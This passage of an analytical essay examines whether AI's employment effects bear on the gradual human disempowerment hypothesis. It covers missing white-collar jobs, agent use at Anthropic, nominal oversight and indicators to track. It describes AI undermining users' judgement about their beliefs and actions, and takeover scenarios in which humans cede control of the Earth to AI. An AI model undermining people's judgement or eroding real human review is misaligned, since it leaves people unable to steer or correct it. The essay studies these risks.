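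These answers have an advantage over the statistical comparisons because respondents name AI as the cause, but they are only managers' judgements. A firm that cut one job counts the same as a firm that cut 1,000, so equal shares of firms reporting increases and decreases would not show that job gains and losses cancel out. The Census question also misses firms that do not use AI themselves but shed staff after losing customers to competitors that do.

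### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). It estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown say the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", and they name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI.

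The estimate depends on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Suppose an industry starts with 30 million jobs. After seven years it would have 34.2 million if it grew by 1.9% a year, but 33.1 million if it grew by 1.4%. Changing the assumed growth rate by half a percentage point therefore changes the estimated number of missing jobs by more than a million.

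Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, arrives at twice the institute's figure in *Three Million Missing Jobs* by extending the faster growth of 2015 to 2019. Judging by the numbers, this estimate also appears to cover a somewhat wider group of jobs.

Timing is another reason not to blame AI for the whole shortfall. Employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). ChatGPT came out that month, and nearly a year later only 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services. AI can hardly have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. Output in these industries kept growing as employment fell, which would happen if AI were replacing staff, but also if firms were cutting staff they had not needed.

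Job advertisements offer more specific evidence for AI's role. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed. This fits the fall in hiring of young workers, but industries that use AI widely may also be the ones that hired most heavily during the pandemic.

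Employers' own answers suggest that AI explains only a small part of the 1.5 million. Firms that use AI employ about 32% of workers in the BTOS, and 2.0% of those firms reported that AI had reduced employment:

0.32 × 0.02 = 0.0064, or about 0.6% of workers

These firms employ fewer than a million people in total, which is less than the number of missing jobs. But the question covered only six months, while the shortfall built up over more than three years. The question was also about changes in total employment, so a manager whose firm would have hired five people but hired nobody could honestly answer "no change".

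## What does the gap imply for forecasts of gradual human disempowerment?

People can lose influence without losing their jobs. An official who follows an AI system's advice on every case keeps their job but decides very little. AI's small effects on employment so far therefore don't show whether people are gradually losing influence.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the hypothesis in detail. They do not assume that AI systems rebel or that their abilities suddenly jump. People and organisations hand over work for sensible reasons of their own, and the combined result is that people can no longer steer the economy, culture or the state. In condensed form, the argument has four premises:

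1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and participation.
2. AI can replace that work and participation.
3. Competition rewards those who replace people.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce each other.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this influence may matter more, although it is harder to notice. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that depends on skilled workers has a reason to pay for schools, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI did the work and governments relied on taxes on AI companies' profits, this influence would weaken even if elections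 continued.

The paper's main evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue. These governments need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still is one, so institutions can survive after a government loses some of the dependence on citizens that shaped them. AI would be a harder test, because even with oil revenue Norway still needs people to run its hospitals and serve in its army.

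*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts the cultural version of this premise. Cultures have had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, to last. That limit would disappear if AI made human labour unnecessary.

### Can AI replace what people contribute?

When earlier machines replaced workers, the workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may take over those tasks too. A calculator did the arithmetic but a person had to know which sum to do, whereas AI can increasingly do both.

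That reply depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they explicitly or implicitly assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while AI still couldn't do a tenth of tasks, employers would need people for that tenth. Under Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model, people's time on those tasks could become more valuable.

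Higher wages might not last, however. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Rising pay would therefore not guarantee that people will stay necessary. But the model assumes that the share of tasks left to people falls to zero within a fixed time, so it is not evidence that AI will take over every task.

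People might also keep some influence by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay wealthy this way while AI makes more of the decisions. They call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. They also cite Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Because the aristocrats lost power to other people, the comparison is better evidence that ownership is a weak defence than that AI would take power.

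### Does competition reward replacing people?

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to fall behind those that don't. They add that AI can work without rest and is cheap to copy, and that employing people involves taxes and labour laws that have few equivalents for AI.

So far the pressure looks weak in most of the economy, since most US firms using AI have changed nothing about their business to use it. Competition can also favour firms that keep people on the work. In the earlier example of price quotes, a firm that paid $5,000 for each missed error lost money by delegating to AI, so a rival that kept its staff could have undercut it. The claim that AI faces few rules is also too broad, since the law usually allows doctors but not AI to prescribe.

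Another of the paper's mechanisms can start before AI is good enough to replace anyone. People and firms may stop investing in skills they expect AI to make worthless, which leaves them more dependent on AI later. Hochstein (2026) raises this concern about programmers in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, because an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of seniors. The recent fall in hiring of young people into exposed jobs is consistent with this, though it has other possible causes.

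### Do the losses reinforce each other?

A natural objection is that institutions keep one another in check. If AI took people's wages, for example, a government could tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would solve the economic problem but create a political one, because citizens would depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes.

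They also doubt that people would notice the danger and stop it in time, because companies that gain from replacing people could use the money to influence laws and public opinion. They cite the tobacco industry's long campaign as a precedent. But many governments eventually restricted smoking, so such campaigns can fail.

This premise is the hardest to test with the evidence on AI use. Surveys and usage logs record who uses AI and for what, but not whether losing influence at work leads to losing influence over government.

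### A company where agents work more hours than people

Anthropic is a useful early case because it has reorganised its own work around agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study.

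The count includes sessions that employees start themselves, plus the hours of any helper agents those sessions use. The ratio is based on a 40-hour week for each employee, so six to one means 240 agent hours per employee per week. A week has only 168 hours, so many agents must be running at the same time. An hour of an agent's time may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a person's, so the ratio does not mean that AI does six-sevenths of the company's work.

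Nobody could read everything these agents write. Hochstein gives the study's estimates of how long one person would need to read a week of their own agents' output at 250 words a minute.

| Department | Reading time | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

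Reading it all would take non-technical staff overall about half the week. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours to read their roughly 6.4 million words, so someone who did nothing else all week would get through 9% of them.

However, good oversight does not require reading every word. Automatic tests can check some of the code, and managers rarely read an employee's rough notes. Code written by agents was also no more likely to be deleted or reversed than code written by people. Like the similar result at the software company that doubled its output, this is evidence against obvious faults, but it does not rule out slower damage.

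People at Anthropic still seem to make many of the decisions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. The share of sessions devoted to "meta-work", such as planning for agents or monitoring them, rose from 10% to 22%. Technical staff who manage nobody also spent 16% more time in meetings, which Wilmers and colleagues think may reflect more discussion of strategy.

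An agent waiting for a person is weak evidence of human judgement, though, because it may need a careful decision or just a click. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Someone who gets many such requests may well start approving them without much thought.

The clearest change in employment at Anthropic was among junior staff. Between March 2025 and June 2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. Their share changed little in non-technical departments. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said AI had led them to hire fewer people, even though the company tripled in size in a year. Anthropic was therefore training fewer of the people who might later supervise agents, although it was not replacing its workforce.

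### How far does Anthropic's experience generalise?

Anthropic sells the agents it studied and benefits if other companies believe they work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report and its framing ahead of an expected stock-market listing. Anthropic did not release the raw data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results.

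The company was also growing rapidly, so better tools are only one possible reason that engineers were each submitting 5.1 times as many code changes as in December 2025. The researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that adopters' output rose. They acknowledge that adoption was not random, so engineers may have started using agents when they had more work that suited agents.

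Few other employers resemble Anthropic, so its experience is a poor guide to how soon other companies will change. Its staff build the technology, and one described an "eternal pressure" to work quickly and use Claude for everything, whereas the median business among Ramp's customers spends very little on AI. But agents can produce more than people have time to read in any organisation that runs enough of them, so other organisations are more likely to share Anthropic's shortage of attention than its speed of adoption.

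In 66 interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. According to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, two-thirds of the companies had reduced hiring because of AI, and only two had abolished jobs and laid off the staff. Of the uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited workers. These are shares of uses, not of money, and companies that use Claude may differ from those that don't.

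Huxiu also describes managers who used AI-generated reports on workloads and errors to question staff in real time. Those workers lost influence to their managers. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues define it, would require people in general, including most managers, to lose influence.

### Exposure scores do not date the process

Some forecasts of disempowerment include dates. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated an additional 50% chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. Critch placed 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040.

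A high exposure score does not make a given date for gradual human disempowerment more likely, because it leaves out everything that delays the delegation of tasks to AI. By Anthropic's calculation, the 2023 scores put 90% of office and administrative tasks within reach of LLMs, but few receptionists or medical secretaries in the American survey used AI. To turn a score into a date, a forecaster would also need to know how long organisations take to delegate a task once AI can do it.

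Evidence of a stable delay would count against this objection. If tasks that became feasible for AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025 were all widely delegated to it about four years later, whatever the occupation, a forecaster could predict delegation by adding four years to the date when AI became able to do a task. The large differences between programmers and clerks make a single delay unlikely, but researchers have not measured delegation often enough to rule one out.

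### Adoption rates do not measure lost influence

A firm can use AI for most of its work while people still choose the goals, judge the results and change course. In 2025, Anthropic's staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of it, according to *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*.

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and a widely shared post misreported this as 80% of engineers having "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) explains that the figure measures the share of code Claude wrote, not the share of engineers who had moved to agents. The figure also does not show who decided what the code should do.

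People can also lose influence where AI adoption is low. Suppose a company uses AI only to rank job applicants, and its recruiters interview just the top ten. The company would look like a light user in most statistics, but AI would have decided who got an interview.

Adoption rates would be a better guide to disempowerment if they rose and fell with the share of important decisions that nobody reviews. Researchers could check this by comparing similar firms with different amounts of AI use. If people in the firms that used AI heavily rarely changed its recommendations and could not explain the ones they accepted, adoption rates would be a useful warning.

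### Slow adoption does not prove safety

Several obstacles may block the same task, so removing one may have little visible effect. Suppose errors, missing software connections and legal rules each independently block 70% of tasks. An organisation delegates a task only if none of the three blocks it. The table shows the share of tasks delegated as each obstacle shrinks until it blocks only 10%.

| Obstacles that have shrunk | Calculation | Tasks delegated |
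|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 2.7% |
| One | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 8.1% |
| Two | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 | 24.3% |
| All three | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 72.9% |

Removing most of the first obstacle adds about 5 percentage points, and removing most of the last adds almost 49. Several obstacles could also shrink together if better AI reduced errors and helped connect old systems, though tasks where the law limits AI use might lag.

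Slow adoption would be more reassuring if there were evidence that obstacles usually disappear one at a time, many years apart, or that new ones replace them. The Utah prescription pilot offers a little support for the second possibility, because Doctronic's AI completed only about a quarter of the refill requests it received after the state waived its rules.

Slow adoption may also hide a loss of human judgement that has already happened. A benefits office may require an official to approve every decision that AI recommends, so its records show people making all the decisions. An official who approves 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. At 2,000 cases, the official has about 14 seconds for each. At that pace the official still signs each one, as the rule requires, but can hardly be judging it.

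Planting errors in the work would show whether human oversight is real or nominal. If reviewers caught most of the errors even when busy, their signatures would be good evidence that people were still in control.

### Which frictions protect human judgement?

An obstacle can delay delegation to AI without giving people any lasting influence. Old software is an example, because once someone connects it to an agent, the connection doesn't require a person to make decisions. With other obstacles, somebody is paid or required to judge the work.

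| Friction | Does it preserve human judgement? | How competition affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Old software and unconnected data | No, it only delays delegation | Firms gain by removing it |
| Confidentiality rules | Mostly not, because a suitable contract or private system can satisfy them | Suppliers gain by offering such systems |
| Cost of errors | Yes, while it pays the firm to have people check | Firms drop checks as AI becomes more accurate |
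| Liability | Yes, if the organisation has to pay for harm | Firms gain by disclaiming it or passing it to others |
| Acts reserved for professionals | Yes, if the professional has time to judge each case | Firms seek waivers, or approve cases faster |

The price-quote example shows how competition can erode checking. A $15 check that caught 80% of errors, each costing $60 to redo, was worthwhile if a missed error cost the firm more than about $250. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, that threshold becomes:

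$15 / (0.01 × 0.80) + $60 = $1,935

A firm that kept checking quotes with smaller potential losses would have higher costs than its rivals. Dropping those checks could be sensible for each firm, as Kulveit and colleagues predict, while people across the economy reviewed less and less.

Firms may also drop checks that are worth keeping, if other people bear the losses. Suppose a missed error does $1,000 of harm but the firm has to pay only $200 of it. At the original 10% error rate, the costs per quote are:

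| | AI, unchecked | AI, checked |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the firm | $21.00 | $24.80 |
| Cost including harm to others | $101.00 | $40.80 |

The firm saves $3.80 by dropping the check, while everyone together loses about $60. Making the firm liable for the full $1,000 would give it a reason to keep the check. Liability can therefore preserve human judgement without a rule that requires it, but only while people catch errors better than the available alternatives do.

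Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that require human oversight to be mostly stopgaps. The more value such a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and countries that keep strict rules may fall behind those that don't. Utah's waivers and the delay to the EU's high-risk duties are consistent with that pressure but don't prove it, because a government may also loosen a rule that was poorly designed or that kept people from useful services.

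A rule is more likely to preserve human judgement if it covers how people review decisions as well as who signs them. It could limit the number of cases per reviewer or require regular tests with planted errors. Reviewers would also need enough experience to disagree with the AI, and *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* warns that heavy use of AI may erode the skills needed to supervise it.

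### What should a forecaster track?

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. They also suggest tracking the complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. Four more immediate indicators would help show whether people are losing influence as organisations use more AI.

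| Indicator | Sign of lost influence | What researchers and governments measure today |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made without review | A growing share of important decisions that no person examines | Isolated cases, such as code reviews at one company, and surveys that ask about full automation |
| How often people overrule AI | Fewer corrections without fewer errors | Pilots such as Doctronic's, but not the whole economy |
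| Ability to revert | More work that an organisation could not do without AI | No regular measure in the main surveys of AI use |
| Labour's share of income | A long fall that AI helps to explain | National accounts, every quarter, but without separating AI's effect |

An overrule rate is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose AI gets 10% of cases wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so they overrule it in 8% of cases. A year later, they overrule it in 2%. AI may have improved, or the reviewers may be paying less attention.

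| | AI's error rate | Errors caught | Overrule rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| AI has improved | 2.5% | 80% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Reviewers pay less attention | 10% | 20% | 2% | 8% |

The last two rows have the same overrule rate, but 16 times as many errors get through when reviewers stop paying attention. Planted errors would show whether reviewers had stopped paying attention. Doctronic's doctors rejected some of the AI's recommendations and some of its refusals, so they were at least willing to disagree.

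An organisation can measure how well it could work without AI by switching the AI off for a day. Suppose an insurer once had ten people who handled 100 claims a week. With AI, four people now handle 150. If the AI stopped working, those four could handle perhaps 40, or 27% of the current workload, and only if they still knew how to process claims without it. The figure would keep falling if experienced staff left and nobody replaced them. Such an organisation may still be free to reject the AI's advice in a single case, but it could not stop using the AI without losing most of its capacity.

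Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations to estimate how often AI undermined people's judgement about their beliefs, values or actions, and found that the potential for this appeared to be increasing. This is relevant to the cultural part of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis. It cannot show whether companies or governments need people less, because someone may rely too heavily on a chatbot while their employer still depends on their work.

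Governments already measure labour's share of income, but the figure is easy to misread. In the United States, employee pay and benefits make up about half of gross domestic income.

Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of US GDP as having stayed near 60% for over a century. Their figure is not comparable with the share based on employee pay, because it comes from a data series that also counts the labour of self-employed people. Comparing the two directly would wrongly suggest a sudden fall of about ten percentage points.

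Labour's share of income can fall for reasons other than AI, including higher profits in industries that employ few people and workers' weaker bargaining power. It was already falling before ChatGPT existed, and few firms say AI has reduced their workforce. The share could also hold steady while people lost influence, if companies paid them well to approve decisions they no longer understood. A long fall would be much stronger evidence of gradual disempowerment if it were largest where organisations had delegated the most work to AI, and if those organisations were also losing the ability to do that work without it.
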